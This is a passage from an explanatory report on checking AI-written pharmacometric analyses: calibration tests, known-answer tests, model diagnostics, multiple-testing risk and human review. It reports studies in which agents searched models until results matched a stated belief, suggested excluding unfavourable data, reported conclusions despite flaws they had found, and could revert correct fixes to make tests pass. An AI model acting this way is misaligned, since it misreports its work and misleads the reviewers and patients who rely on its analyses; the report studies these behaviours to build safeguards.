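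Even a correct program's 95% intervals may not cover the true values exactly 95% of the time. Cochrane and colleagues simulated 30 groups of patients under each of several conditions and fitted them with the first-order conditional method and with SAEM. Both methods had coverage somewhat below 95%, and both underestimated the variability between patients. With 30 groups, the standard error of the coverage for one parameter is 4 percentage points. They started each fit with the typical values set to the truth, so their results don't show how well a fit recovers from poor starting values, which ruined one of PKGPT's runs. Each fit took 3 to 4 seconds, so 500 fits would take about half an hour.

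### Simulation-based calibration

Some pharmacometric models are Bayesian. The modeler starts with a prior distribution, which describes the plausible parameter values before the trial, and a program such as Stan combines it with the data to produce a posterior distribution. The program returns the posterior as a large set of random draws.

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for such programs. The tester draws a true value from the prior, simulates data with it, fits the model and counts how many posterior draws fall below the true value. This count, called the rank, lies between 0 and 99 when there are 99 independent draws. If the program is correct, every rank is equally likely, so after 1,000 simulated datasets, each bar of a 50-bar histogram of the ranks should contain about 20 datasets.

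The shape of an uneven histogram gives a clue to the fault:

| Shape of the histogram | Likely fault |
|---|---|
| High in the middle | The posterior is too wide, so the program overstates the uncertainty |
| High at both ends | The posterior is too narrow, or successive draws are too similar to one another |
| Sloping up toward high ranks | The estimates are too low |
| Sloping up toward low ranks | The estimates are too high |

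In one experiment, Talts and colleagues simulated a regression coefficient with a standard deviation of 10 but fitted it with a prior standard deviation of 1. The histogram was high at both ends, as expected for a posterior that is too narrow.

They argue that a single simulated dataset can mislead, because a correct program will sometimes miss the true value by chance and a faulty one with very wide intervals will nearly always include it. Their general point holds, but their numerical example mistakes the posterior variance, 0.5, for the standard deviation, which is 0.71. The true value is therefore 1.5 standard deviations from the estimate, not more than two, so the correct program would not look wrong in this case.

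The original test cannot detect a program that ignores the data and returns the prior, because the true value and the draws then come from the same distribution and the ranks are even. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) solve this problem by also ranking quantities that depend on the data, such as the likelihood. They stress that the test compares two implementations of one model, the simulator and the fitting program. An uneven histogram shows that the two don't match, but not which one is wrong, and the test can't detect differences between real patients and the model.

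Researchers have also begun to use such simulations to correct the intervals, as in *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026). That makes sense when the intervals are wrong because of a known approximation. If they are wrong because of a mistake in AI-written code, widening them would only hide the mistake.

### Trials of a drug that does nothing

For the analysis of a clinical trial, the most important known answer is that an ineffective drug should rarely appear to work. The tester simulates many trials in which the drug has no effect, runs the analysis program on each and counts how often it declares success. If the plan allows a false-positive rate of 2.5%, then with 10,000 simulated trials the standard error is

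√(0.025 × 0.975 / 10,000) = 0.0016,

or 0.16 percentage points. A correct program should nearly always land between 2.2% and 2.8%.

Suppose a trial gives each patient the same drug in both eyes, and the analysis program treats the two eyes as independent, as the agents in the eye study did. If the correlation between a patient's eyes is 0.5, the true variance of the treatment difference is 1.5 times what the program assumes. The false-positive rate is then about 5.5%, more than double the 2.5% target, and 1,000 simulated trials would be enough to detect the excess. But the simulator has to generate correlated eyes. If an agent wrote it with the same assumption of independence, the simulated rate would be about 2.5% and the error would go undetected.

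Population modelers can run a similar test on an agent that selects covariates. At the usual threshold of 3.84, an agent that tests ten unrelated covariates will include at least one of them about 40% of the time.

"No effect" also covers many situations. The recovery rate could be 30% on both the drug and placebo, or 60% on both, and the false-positive rate may differ between these cases. FDA's guidance on adaptive trials, in which early results can change the design, covers trials designed using simulation. Regulators have been cautious about evidence from simulations. Yang, Thompson and Sklar (2022), in *Guarantees for Comprehensive Simulation Assessment of Statistical Methods*, report that FDA asked for more simulations or scenarios in three of the five case studies in its program for complex designs.

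Yang and colleagues' own contribution is a mathematical limit on how much the false-positive rate can change between the settings that someone has simulated. For a result that follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the limit works out to

f(v) ≤ f(0)^(1 − 1/q) × e^((q − 1)v²/2),

where f(0) is the rate at the simulated setting, f(v) is the rate at a distance v from it, and q is any number above 1. Choosing the q that makes the right-hand side smallest gives the tightest limit. If the rate is 2.5% at the simulated setting, it can be at most 3.3% at a distance of 0.1 and 2.6% at a distance of 0.02. A company can therefore simulate a fine enough grid, tighten the threshold for success a little, and have a guarantee for the whole range. The guarantee assumes that the data follow the simulated type of distribution and that the program in the simulation is the one that will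 analyze the trial.

### The variance error and the exponent error

Simulating patients quickly exposes the variance error, in which an agent copies a standard deviation of 0.3 into NONMEM's $OMEGA block without squaring it. The tester simulates 1,000 patients with the control stream and calculates the standard deviation of the logarithm of their clearances. The result should be within about 0.01 of 0.30, but the wrong file gives 0.55. The tester can also avoid logarithms by counting the patients whose clearance is between 3.7 and 6.7 L/h. Under the plan, about two thirds should fall in that range, but the wrong file gives 42%.

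Recovery alone could miss this error. If the same control stream simulates the data and refits them, it simulates with a variance of 0.3 and estimates about 0.3. The tester therefore has to compare the spread of the simulated patients with the plan. The test value must also be something other than 1, because a variance of 1 gives a standard deviation of 1. Morris and colleagues describe this error in Stata, whose random-number function takes a standard deviation where programmers often expect a variance.

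The exponent error is harder to find. If the agent writes an exponent of 1, simulates 500 trials with that control stream and refits them, the average clearance is 5 L/h, the intervals cover the true value about as often as they should, and every measure looks good. Adding simulated children does not help, because their clearances follow the wrong exponent too. The model would pass simulation-based calibration for the same reason. For a 10 kg child, it would even pass the check that exposure times clearance equals the dose, because the code uses the same wrong clearance to compute the exposure and to convert it back to a dose (32.2 × 0.714 = 23 mg).

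A hand-worked child exposes the error, provided the numbers come from the specification:

5 × (10/70)^0.75 = 1.16 L/h, so a 23 mg dose should give an AUC of 19.8.

The wrong code gives 32.2. For rounder numbers, a tester can use a weight of 4.375 kg, one sixteenth of 70 kg. The clearance should then be 5/8 = 0.625 L/h, because 16^0.75 is exactly 8. An exponent of 1 gives half that. Testing only a 70 kg patient would miss the error, because both exponents give 5 L/h.

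A recovery test can also work if someone else writes the simulator from the plan. If half of the simulated patients weigh 10 kg, half weigh 70 kg, and all follow the correct exponent, the wrong control stream would estimate a clearance of about 6.4 L/h at 70 kg instead of the true 5 L/h.

### Tests that an AI writes for its own code

An agent can write all of these tests in minutes, but if it writes them in the session that produced the code, it may take the expected answers from the code. A test for the 10 kg child would then expect the code's AUC of 32.2, and it would pass.

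Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often language models write tests that treat a bug as correct behavior in ordinary software. They asked 11 models to write tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs, showing them either the faulty or the corrected code, and ran each test on both versions. When the models saw the faulty code, 3.84% of their tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one, compared with 0.46% when they saw the corrected code. The share of tests that would have found the bug was 2.98% when the models saw the faulty code and 8.51% when they saw the corrected code.

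The language models that wrote the most bug-finding tests from correct code also wrote the most tests that confirmed a bug, so a stronger model may not solve the problem. Removing the code helped. Zhao and colleagues had each language model use the faulty code to describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from the description alone. Bug-confirming tests fell to 2.69%, and bug-finding tests rose to 4.50%. When the language model also saw the faulty code while writing tests, bug-confirming tests stayed at 3.80%. Drug companies have a better starting point, because their analysis plan exists before the code does.

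Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, studied what happens when AI writes both the program and its tests. They collected 6,066 faulty programs, keeping only the hardest fault for each task. The AI-written tests ran inputs that made about a third of the programs give a wrong result, but detected only 1–2% of the faults because the tests' expected answers were also wrong. Writing the expected answers from the task description, with the code hidden, helped only modestly on average. The study used smaller language models and left out the many faults that almost any test would catch, so 1–2% is not a typical rate for all errors. Still, it shows that testing a model on a patient whose data trigger an error achieves little if the expected answer is wrong.

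Other studies are more favorable to AI. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), a language model given relevant project context wrote tests that caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, while the existing human tests caught 17%. The human tests were general-purpose, so the comparison shows the value of adding tests more than any advantage over a careful human tester. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) found that agents' tests were not dramatically weaker than human tests in how strictly they checked results.

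In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026), Claude's tests detected 75% of planted code changes, while human-written tests detected 57%. But this measure treats the existing code as correct. A test that expects an AUC of 32.2 for the 10 kg child would score well, because it would fail after almost any change to the exponent, including the correction to 0.75.

Wrong expectations in an agent's tests can also misdirect a repair (*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, 2026). For example, if the pharmacologist corrects the exponent to 0.75 and the old test then fails, an agent told to make all tests pass may change the exponent back to 1.

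It is safest to write the tests from the plan before the agent writes any code, and to keep them in a file the agent can run but not edit. A separate AI session can draft them if it sees only the plan. It may still misread the plan the same way the coding session does, so a person should calculate the expected values for the few patients on whom the dose depends. This takes a few minutes with a calculator and doesn't require reading the control stream.

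### Formal proof

A test covers only the inputs that someone tries, whereas a formal proof can cover every possible input. A language model can write the proof, because a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows logically, can confirm it without relying on whoever wrote it.

Proof suits the parts of an analysis that are exactly defined. It could show that a dataset script never drops a patient who meets the written criteria, that reordering the rows never changes the output, or that the clearance code computes 5 × (WT/70)^0.75 at every weight. The StatClaim language already does something similar for the statistics in an analysis plan.

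The fitting itself is much harder to prove correct. NONMEM approximates the likelihood and searches for the lowest OFV using rounded arithmetic, so proving that a run has found the best fit is usually impractical. Recovery tests and refitting with a second program are more realistic checks. Proofs about the code also cannot show that a column marked mg/L contains values in mg/L, or that infants clear the drug as the exponent predicts.

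Someone also has to translate the plan into the exact statement to be proved, and may make a mistake. If the statement wrongly gives the exponent as 1, the checker will accept a valid proof that code with the same error matches the statement.

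## Comparing the model with patient data

A test with a known answer shows whether the code follows the plan, but not whether the plan describes real patients. If clearance in infants scales with body weight by a different exponent from the planned 0.75, the code can pass every such test and still give the wrong dose. To find such mistakes, modelers compare the model's predictions with patient measurements, using a standard set of plots and statistics. FDA recommends using several of them.

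### The standard diagnostics

The simplest plot shows each measured concentration against the model's prediction, and the points should scatter around the diagonal. A population prediction uses only the patient's dose and covariates. An individual prediction also uses the patient's η, which the software estimates from that patient's measurements.

In *Model evaluation of continuous data pharmacometric models*, Nguyen, Mouksassi and colleagues simulated 180 patients on a drug with two compartments and fitted several deliberately wrong models. A one-compartment model predicted high concentrations too low, so the points on the plot of observed against predicted concentrations visibly left the diagonal. A wrong residual-error model was hard to spot because the predictions don't depend on it. The plot of individual predictions also hides missing covariates. Half of the simulated patients took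 a second medicine that changed their clearance. When the model left this out, the software gave those patients a different η, and their individual curves still fit.

Residual plots are more sensitive. A residual is the measured value minus the predicted one, and the software divides it by the spread the model predicts. If the model is right, these weighted residuals average about 0 and have a standard deviation of about 1. A drift over time suggests that the model's structure is wrong. PKGPT's warfarin model, which lacked the absorption delay, should leave negative residuals in the first hour, since it predicts drug in the blood before any has arrived. A cone shape suggests that the residual-error model is wrong, and a trend against weight or kidney function suggests a missing covariate, provided the residuals come from population predictions. A correct model can also show a trend, for instance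 when doctors adjusted doses in response to earlier measurements.

Besides the fit, modelers check how precisely the parameters are estimated. The relative standard error is the standard error as a percentage of the estimate, and NONMEM usually calculates it from how sharply the OFV rises around the best fit. Modelers can also use the bootstrap, which refits the model to many datasets made by drawing patients at random from the original one, with repeats allowed. Berezowska, Hayden and colleagues (2024), in *Recommended approaches for integration of population pharmacokinetic modelling with precision dosing*, also recommend checking the condition number, and advise against using a model in the clinic if it is above 1,000. A high value means some parameters can change together with hardly any effect on the fit.

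Shrinkage, which PKGPT and APOD both monitor, determines how far a modeler can trust any plot based on individual estimates. It is

shrinkage = 1 − SD(η̂) / ω,

where SD(η̂) is the standard deviation of the estimated η values and ω is the model's estimate of the true spread. It arises because the software weighs each patient's measurements against the population. Suppose a patient's samples alone point to a clearance of 7.5 L/h, but with an uncertainty as large as the spread between patients. The estimate then lands halfway, on the log scale, between 7.5 and the typical 5, at 6.1 L/h. If every patient's data were this weak, shrinkage would be 29%. Some software uses variances in place of standard deviations, and would report 50% for the same fit.

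According to *Importance of Shrinkage in Empirical Bayes Estimates for Diagnostics*, plots of individual estimates need caution once shrinkage exceeds about 20% to 30%, because they can hide a real covariate effect or show a false one. PKGPT starts simplifying a model only at 95% shrinkage. Kwack and colleagues report that shrinkage for volume in PKGPT's theophylline model was 85%, too low to trigger simplification, although the estimated volume was nearly three times the expert's.

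The visual predictive check tests the whole model, including its variability. The modeler simulates the trial perhaps 1,000 times, with the same doses, sampling times and covariates, and calculates the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the concentrations at each time in each simulation. Each percentile of the real data should lie within the range of the same percentile across the simulations. This check can catch the variance error if the modeler has fixed the variance at the wrong value, because the simulated concentrations then spread too widely. If patients received very different doses, the modeler first has to correct for the differences, because otherwise the percentiles mostly reflect who got which dose.

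Nguyen and colleagues show that the simpler plots can miss a wrong model. They simulated 32 patients on warfarin, which slows the production of clotting proteins, so its effect appears only as the body uses up the existing ones. They then fitted a model that wrongly attributed the delay to the time the drug takes to reach its site of action. The plots of observed against predicted values and the individual curves looked fine, but in the visual predictive check only the median was right, and the upper and lower percentiles were wrong. Even the correct model seemed to underestimate the highest values because there were so few patients, so an agent with a strict rule about percentiles could have rejected it.

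### One curve, two sets of parameters

All of these diagnostics compare predictions with data, so they can't separate two models that make the same predictions. The running example has such a twin. With complete absorption, the Bateman equation is

C(t) = [dose × ka / (V × (ka − ke))] × (e^(−ke·t) − e^(−ka·t)).

Now exchange ka and ke, and replace V with V × ke/ka. The first factor becomes

dose × ke / [(V × ke/ka) × (ke − ka)] = dose × ka / [V × (ke − ka)],

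which is the original factor with the opposite sign. The second factor also changes sign, so the product is the same at every moment. Clearance doesn't change either, because ka × (V × ke/ka) = ke × V.

| | Fast absorption | Slow absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate constant | 1 per hour | 0.1 per hour |
| Elimination rate constant | 0.1 per hour | 1 per hour |
| Volume | 50 L | 5 L |
| Clearance | 5 L/h | 5 L/h |
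| Peak after 100 mg by mouth | 1.55 mg/L at 2.56 h | 1.55 mg/L at 2.56 h |
| Concentration just after 100 mg into a vein | 2 mg/L | 20 mg/L |
| Half-life after a dose into a vein | 6.9 h | 0.69 h |
| Peak after 100 mg by mouth if clearance halves | 1.71 mg/L | 2.67 mg/L |

Pharmacologists call the slow-absorption case flip-flop kinetics. A company that used the wrong column to develop an intravenous form could expose patients to ten times the concentration it expected. The last row matters even for a tablet, because a patient with failing kidneys has the same AUC of 40 mg·h/L under both models but a peak more than 50% higher under the second.

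Oral data alone can't show which of the two rates is the absorption rate, however many samples each patient gives. *Flip-Flop Pharmacokinetics in Pregnancy and the Future of Obstetric Pharmacology* lists early and late sampling among the remedies, but extra samples only make the estimates of the two rates more precise. The problem doesn't show up in the standard errors either, because the OFV rises steeply around each solution. In PKGPT's tobramycin model, by contrast, the fit barely depended on the peripheral volume, and the covariance step failed.

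NONMEM may find either solution, depending on the starting values, which an agent chooses. In a population model, the two solutions may have different OFVs, but only because of the assumptions about variability. If clearance, volume and absorption vary independently in one solution, they must be correlated in the other. The two solutions therefore fit equally well if the model allows every correlation, but one will fit better if the model allows none.

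This happened with nintedanib, a drug for lung cancer and lung fibrosis. *Population pharmacokinetics of nintedanib, an inhibitor of tyrosine kinases* reports that the trial data did not clearly distinguish the two solutions. The modelers chose slow absorption because its OFV was consistently lower and the alternative implied a volume of 10,700 L. The large volume is a weaker reason than it seems, because oral data give only the volume divided by the absorbed fraction. If patients absorbed a tenth of the dose, the true volume would be 1,070 L.

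An intravenous dose shows directly which fitted rate is absorption and which is elimination. Comparing two oral forms also works, since a faster-dissolving tablet changes only the absorption rate. The body absorbs the HIV drug lenacapavir very slowly after an injection under the skin or into muscle. *Pharmacokinetics, Pharmacodynamics, Efficacy and Drug Resistance Selection of Injectable Long‐Acting Lenacapavir* took the drug's elimination rate from oral dosing and kept it fixed.

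Without such data, a modeler can use physiology. A tablet usually passes through the small intestine, where the body absorbs most drugs, in about four hours. At an absorption rate of 0.1 per hour, a patient would absorb only 33% of the dose in that time, which fits poorly with complete absorption. Fast absorption is therefore more likely in the running example, unless the tablet releases its drug slowly.

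A similar swap can occur when an agent adds a single extra compartment to delay absorption. *Exact solutions and equi-dosing regimen regions for multi-dose pharmacokinetics models* proves that the data then can't distinguish the rate from that compartment to the next from the rate into the blood, though the ambiguity doesn't affect the elimination rate. With two or more delay compartments, the ambiguity disappears.

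### The cost of many attempts

A good fit also means less if someone tried many models to get it. Suppose an agent tests 20 covariates that have no effect, and accepts any that lowers the OFV by more than 3.84. Each has a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

Testing 20 covariates on both clearance and volume takes 40 tests. If no covariate has a real effect and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% significance level is 87%. Covariates such as weight and kidney function tend to be correlated, which lowers this chance somewhat.

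PKGPT reduces the risk with a second step, in which a covariate stays only if removing it raises the OFV by more than 6.63. This threshold corresponds to the 1% level and cuts the 64% chance to about 18%. To keep the overall chance at 5%, each of the 20 tests would need a threshold of about 9.1. But a stricter threshold also discards more real effects, and PKGPT already missed the effect of kidney function on tobramycin at 3.84. It makes more sense to include covariates with a well-established effect from the start and keep the strict threshold for the others.

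Searching for a model structure carries the same danger, but no simple formula gives the false-positive rate because the candidates are often not special cases of one another. The standard errors in the final table also don't account for the search, because NONMEM calculates them as if the chosen model had been the only one.

Agents can search through many models quickly and very cheaply. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 survey data on whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent fitted 100 models in ten rounds and reported one, which took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. Some prompts stated a pro-immigration belief and others an anti-immigration one, but none asked for a particular result. The two groups reached opposing conclusions, even after the researchers had shuffled the data to break any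 link between immigration and attitudes. The groups' results hardly differed after the first round but diverged as the agents searched. Each agent then tended to report a model that suited its stated belief.

Reviewers could not see this in the reports. Across four such questions, 86% of the analyses passed an AI review for major errors. In a sample of 40 analyses, 78% passed review by most of the human experts on their panel. A reviewer who sees only a final pharmacometric model cannot see it either. A sentence in the prompt such as "we expect no effect of kidney function" could have the same influence as the stated belief.

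Other evidence suggests that agents resist some of this pressure. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), researchers explicitly told two coding agents to pick the defensible analysis whose result was closest to a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26% for one agent and from 23% to 25% for the other, but both increases could be due to chance. The first agent's written verdict did shift, so a reader should check the numbers and not rely on the summary.

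When companies use AI agents, the pressure for a favorable result often comes from the person requesting the analysis. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that analyzed online experiments, in which two groups of users see different versions of a product. Some experimenters wanted a positive result, and in some sessions the agent suggested leaving out the unfavorable days. The company now audits finished sessions for exclusions made after someone had seen the results, and for searches across many measures or time periods.

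A plan written in advance is the first protection, but its value depends on when the data became available. A modeler cannot run an agent on the results of a trial that is still blinded, but could run it on pooled data from older studies and write the plan afterward. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) raises this problem for research that uses language models as instruments, because anyone can run and revise the analysis immediately and as often as they like.

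The second protection is a full log, which shows how many models the agent tried. Miao and colleagues also propose having many agents repeat the analysis to see how unusual the reported result is among the plausible ones. For example, a company could run its agent 20 times and compare the recommended doses. If the submitted dose lay at the edge of the range, the company would have to explain why. A dose in the middle could still be wrong, because repeated runs can share a mistake.

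### Data the agent never saw

The third protection is to keep some patients' data away from the agent. The split has to be by patient, because samples from one person resemble each other. Ferrara and colleagues gave APOD a random 70% of the patients or mice, then fixed the model's typical values, variances and residual error and applied it to the rest. They split only datasets with at least 20 individuals, because 30% of a smaller group would be too few to judge the model.

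In a study of 300 adults, holding back 90 for validation raises the standard error of typical clearance only from 1.7% to 2.1%. With 12 patients, the company is better off fitting the model to all the data and validating it on a later study. Held-back data stop being an independent test once the agent has seen the result and revised the model, so a person should keep them where the agent has no access.

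The result also depends on how the modeler uses the new data. In the platelet study, APOD's model explained 84% of the variation in patients' lowest counts when it used each patient's early measurements, but only 6% without them. The 84% figure is relevant to a doctor adjusting treatment after one cycle, and the 6% figure to anyone choosing a starting dose.

External validation tests a model on data from a different study, and models that fit their own data well often perform poorly on the new data. *Systematic Evaluation of Voriconazole Pharmacokinetic Models without Pharmacogenetic Information for Bayesian Forecasting* tested published models of an antifungal drug on critically ill patients, and all but one significantly misdescribed the measurements. *External Evaluation of Population Pharmacokinetic Models and Bayes-Based Dosing of Infliximab* found that only some of eight models of an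 arthritis and bowel-disease drug performed well. These failures don't prove coding errors, because the new patients may have differed from the original ones.

A validation study needs enough patients and a wide enough range of body weights. With 30 patients and 30% variability in clearance, the standard error of typical clearance is 5.5%, so the study would reveal a bias of about 11% or more. If all 30 were adults near 70 kg, it would still miss a wrong weight exponent. External validation is clearly worth doing when a labeled dose depends on the model and the patients differ from those in the original data, which fits M15's principle that higher risk calls for more evaluation. It usually isn't worth doing when the model is used to choose sampling times in an internal study.

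### Sensitivity analysis and physiological limits

In a sensitivity analysis, the modeler changes one assumption at a time and recalculates the answer. Berezowska and colleagues recommend refitting the final model with and without the observations excluded as outliers. An agent can run many of these analyses overnight, so there is little reason to skip them for any model that affects a dose.

Alternative models should be compared by the decisions they lead to, rather than parameter by parameter. Under either set of swapped rates, 100 mg by mouth gives an AUC of 20, so a company that needs only the average exposure from a tablet doesn't have to determine which set is correct. If it needs an intravenous dose, the two sets give answers that differ too much for it to proceed. A sensitivity analysis can show when an expensive study is unnecessary, but it covers only the assumptions that someone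 thought to vary.

Checking estimates against physiological limits takes minutes and should be part of every analysis. In PKGPT's third run on theophylline, clearance was 2.38 L/h/kg, or 167 L/h for a 70 kg adult. The liver, which eliminates most of the drug, receives only about 90 L of blood per hour, so the estimate is impossible. A similar check would have flagged the peripheral volume in PKGPT's tobramycin model.

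A pharmacologist should write the ranges into the plan before the fit, because it is easy to find a reason for a strange value afterward. An agent can then check the estimates against them automatically. But the ranges have to be wide enough to cover real differences between drugs (volumes of distribution of 5 L and 50 L are each normal for some drugs), so many errors fall inside them.

### Which check catches which error

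In the table, "data diagnostics" means the plots, precision measures and visual predictive check on the original data. A second program is a separate program that someone wrote from the plan.

| Error | Second program | Known-answer test | Data diagnostics | Physiological range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent of 1 where the plan has 0.75 | Yes, if the comparison includes a child | Yes, with a hand-worked child | No, with adults of similar weight | Unlikely |
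| Standard deviation entered as a fixed variance | Yes | Yes, if the tester compares the spread with the plan | Yes, in the visual predictive check | Unlikely |
| One study's concentrations in the wrong units | Only if it also prepares the data | No, if the test uses simulated data | Sometimes, but a covariate can absorb the error | Sometimes, through the volume |
| Eligible patients dropped at a limit | Only if it reads the limit differently | Yes, with an invented patient at the limit | No | No |
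| Missing absorption delay, in both plan and code | No | No | Yes, in early residuals | Sometimes |
| Swapped absorption and elimination rates | Only from different starting values | Parameter recovery can show that two solutions exist | No, with oral data alone | Sometimes |
| Parameter the data cannot determine | Often, because the estimates differ | Yes, in parameter recovery | Yes, through precision | Often |
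| False covariate after many attempts | No, if the plan already includes it | Only the search's general error rate | No, only new data can | Sometimes |
| Plan names the wrong baseline reading | No | No | No | No |

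## What a human reviewer can and cannot catch

A human reviewer has to run these checks, read the results and decide whether to trust the model. The reviewer compares the code with the specification, the results with what a pharmacologist would expect, and the AI's account of its work with what it did.

To compare the code with the specification, the reviewer needs to know the programming language well enough to notice missing lines as well as wrong ones. In the running example, the reviewer checks the exponent of 0.75, the reference weight of 70 kg, the variance in $OMEGA and the treatment of samples below the assay limit. A one-compartment control stream fits on a page, so an experienced modeler could probably check these within an hour. The script that built the dataset is often longer and takes more time.

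Judging the results takes pharmacology and very little programming. If the plan already lists plausible ranges, it takes minutes.

The reviewer needs the full log to check the AI's summary. The numbers in the summary should match NONMEM's output, and the summary should mention every crash and rejected model. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) cites a study of 800 agent runs on tasks from published papers. In 82.5% of the analyses, the agent found a flaw in its own work and still reported the original conclusion. Software can do part of the work of comparing the summary with the log. Zhou's system rejects a report if any number in it lacks a source in a recorded tool output, the user's request or a stated place in a cited paper.

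### How often people miss errors in AI work

The clearest measurement comes from a study of programmers. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether AI-written assertions for short functions were correct. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether a function's result meets a condition. The programmers recognized 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, no better than chance. Their confidence was about the same for both kinds, roughly 4 out of 5.

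Suppose 5% of a large set of assertions are wrong and these programmers review them all. They would reject 26% of the correct assertions and accept 51% of the wrong ones, so 3.5% of the accepted assertions would still be wrong.

These rates do not transfer directly to pharmacometrics. The programmers spent about five minutes on each item, and older language models had written the assertions. A reviewer at a drug company has more time and more at stake. But the mistakes were familiar. One assertion that Kaufman and Murali discuss compares the values of two numbers instead of their positions in a list. That mistake is as easy to overlook as a strict inequality at the limit of an age range.

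Analysts also miss larger errors. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, gave 20 professionals 30 minutes and a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The dataset did not record who had left, and the instructions pointed this out. Without intervention, the agent made up the missing outcome from the same variables it then used as predictors, so its accuracy of about 90% was meaningless. This fault appeared in 11 of the 15 submitted notebooks that contained a trained model. The pharmacometric equivalent would be finding that clearance depends on a covariate calculated from the drug concentrations.

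In a study of 20 people by Ma and colleagues, participants with more data-science expertise questioned the agent's assumptions more often and finished less of the task. Those who trusted the agent more were more confident, but their notebooks were no better. Ma and colleagues treat these patterns as hypotheses because the sample was so small.

Medicine has the best evidence on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard contradictory information. A review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3%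 and 45.5%.

Training in AI does not remove automation bias either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. Those who received sound recommendations scored 84.9%, and those whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%.

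A pharmacometric reviewer is in much the same position as the radiologists, because the reviewer sees the agent's finished model before forming an opinion. A run of good models may also make the reviewer less careful, as the ten correct suggestions were meant to do to the radiologists. This is another reason to put the plausible ranges in the plan before the fit.

### Understanding code that someone else wrote

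Reviewers need to understand the code, and relying on AI seems to make that harder. Shen and Tamkin (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026) randomly assigned 52 developers to learn an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. On a 27-point quiz taken afterward without AI, the assisted group scored 4.15 points lower. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which are closest to a reviewer's work. The assistant did not make the group significantly faster.

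Quiz scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Those who had it write all the code averaged 39%. Those who asked only conceptual questions, or who generated code and then questioned the assistant until they understood it, averaged at least 65%. Each group had two to seven people, so the comparison is only suggestive.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people understand the code they write with AI. In the study, 54 computer science students built a small web game with either an agent that edited the code or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students who used the agent built more accurate games but did much worse on questions about how their code worked. Among these students, beginners built games as accurate as experts' but understood their code less well. A manager therefore cannot tell from a working model whether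 the person who submitted it could have found a mistake in it.

Both experiments tested students or developers on short tasks, using language models that are now old. Newer agents write better code but leave people even less to do, so the loss of understanding could be greater. *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that 64.2% of surveyed practitioners named skill loss as a challenge. Pharmacometrics depends on a small number of people who learned to review control streams by writing them, so companies have reason to keep having trainees write some models by hand.

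### The pharmacologist who does not program

Some scientists know the drug well but cannot read NONMEM code. The closest study of reviewers like them is Virk and Liu (2025), *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, in which ten marketing and sales professionals read plain-language explanations of AI analyses of sales data. Virk and Liu had checked that the explanations matched the code, warned participants that the AI often made mistakes, and offered a bonus for finding the most. Even so, no flaw was found consistently, and some serious flaws were missed by everyone. Participants were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. For example, most did not notice that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, although anyone in marketing knows that holidays affect sales.

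Scientists working on their own data have an advantage because they know what the raw data should look like. Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten biologists using an agent to analyze tissue images. All ten checked its work against images, and four opened the data in a separate viewer they already knew. Eight had trouble following what the agent was doing. A pharmacologist likewise needs the raw concentrations in a familiar tool, not only the plots the agent selects.

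A reviewer who knows the subject can still miss most errors. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments at an X-ray facility in which the human scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the errors made by one group of agents. The scientist often noticed results that made no physical sense, while the agents found problems in code and logs. Other agents on the team may have caught some errors before the scientist could, so these figures probably understate what a person working alone would find.

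A reviewer who checks only whether estimates are plausible can miss a wrongly centered covariate. The plan divides weight by 70 kg, so θ is the clearance of a 70 kg patient, 5 L/h. Suppose the agent divides by 80 kg instead, but the report still describes θ as the clearance at 70 kg. NONMEM will then estimate θ at about 5.53 L/h, which is just as plausible as 5. The fit and the model's own predictions don't change, but anyone who calculates a dose from the published value will give every patient about 11% too much.

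The pharmacologist would not see this error in the code but could find it with a calculator. The reported clearance implies an AUC of 100 / 5.53 = 18.1 mg·h/L for a 70 kg patient taking 100 mg, whereas the fitted model predicts 20. The table shows which checks this person could do alone.

| Check | Can the pharmacologist do it alone? |
|---|---|
| Estimates fall within the ranges in the plan | Yes |
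| Numbers of patients and samples match the trial records | Yes |
| Numbers in the AI's summary match NONMEM's output file | Yes |
| Predicted AUC matches a hand calculation for a child and an adult | Yes, once someone has run the model for those patients |
| Covariates are centered as the report states | Indirectly, through the same predictions; a colleague has to read the code |
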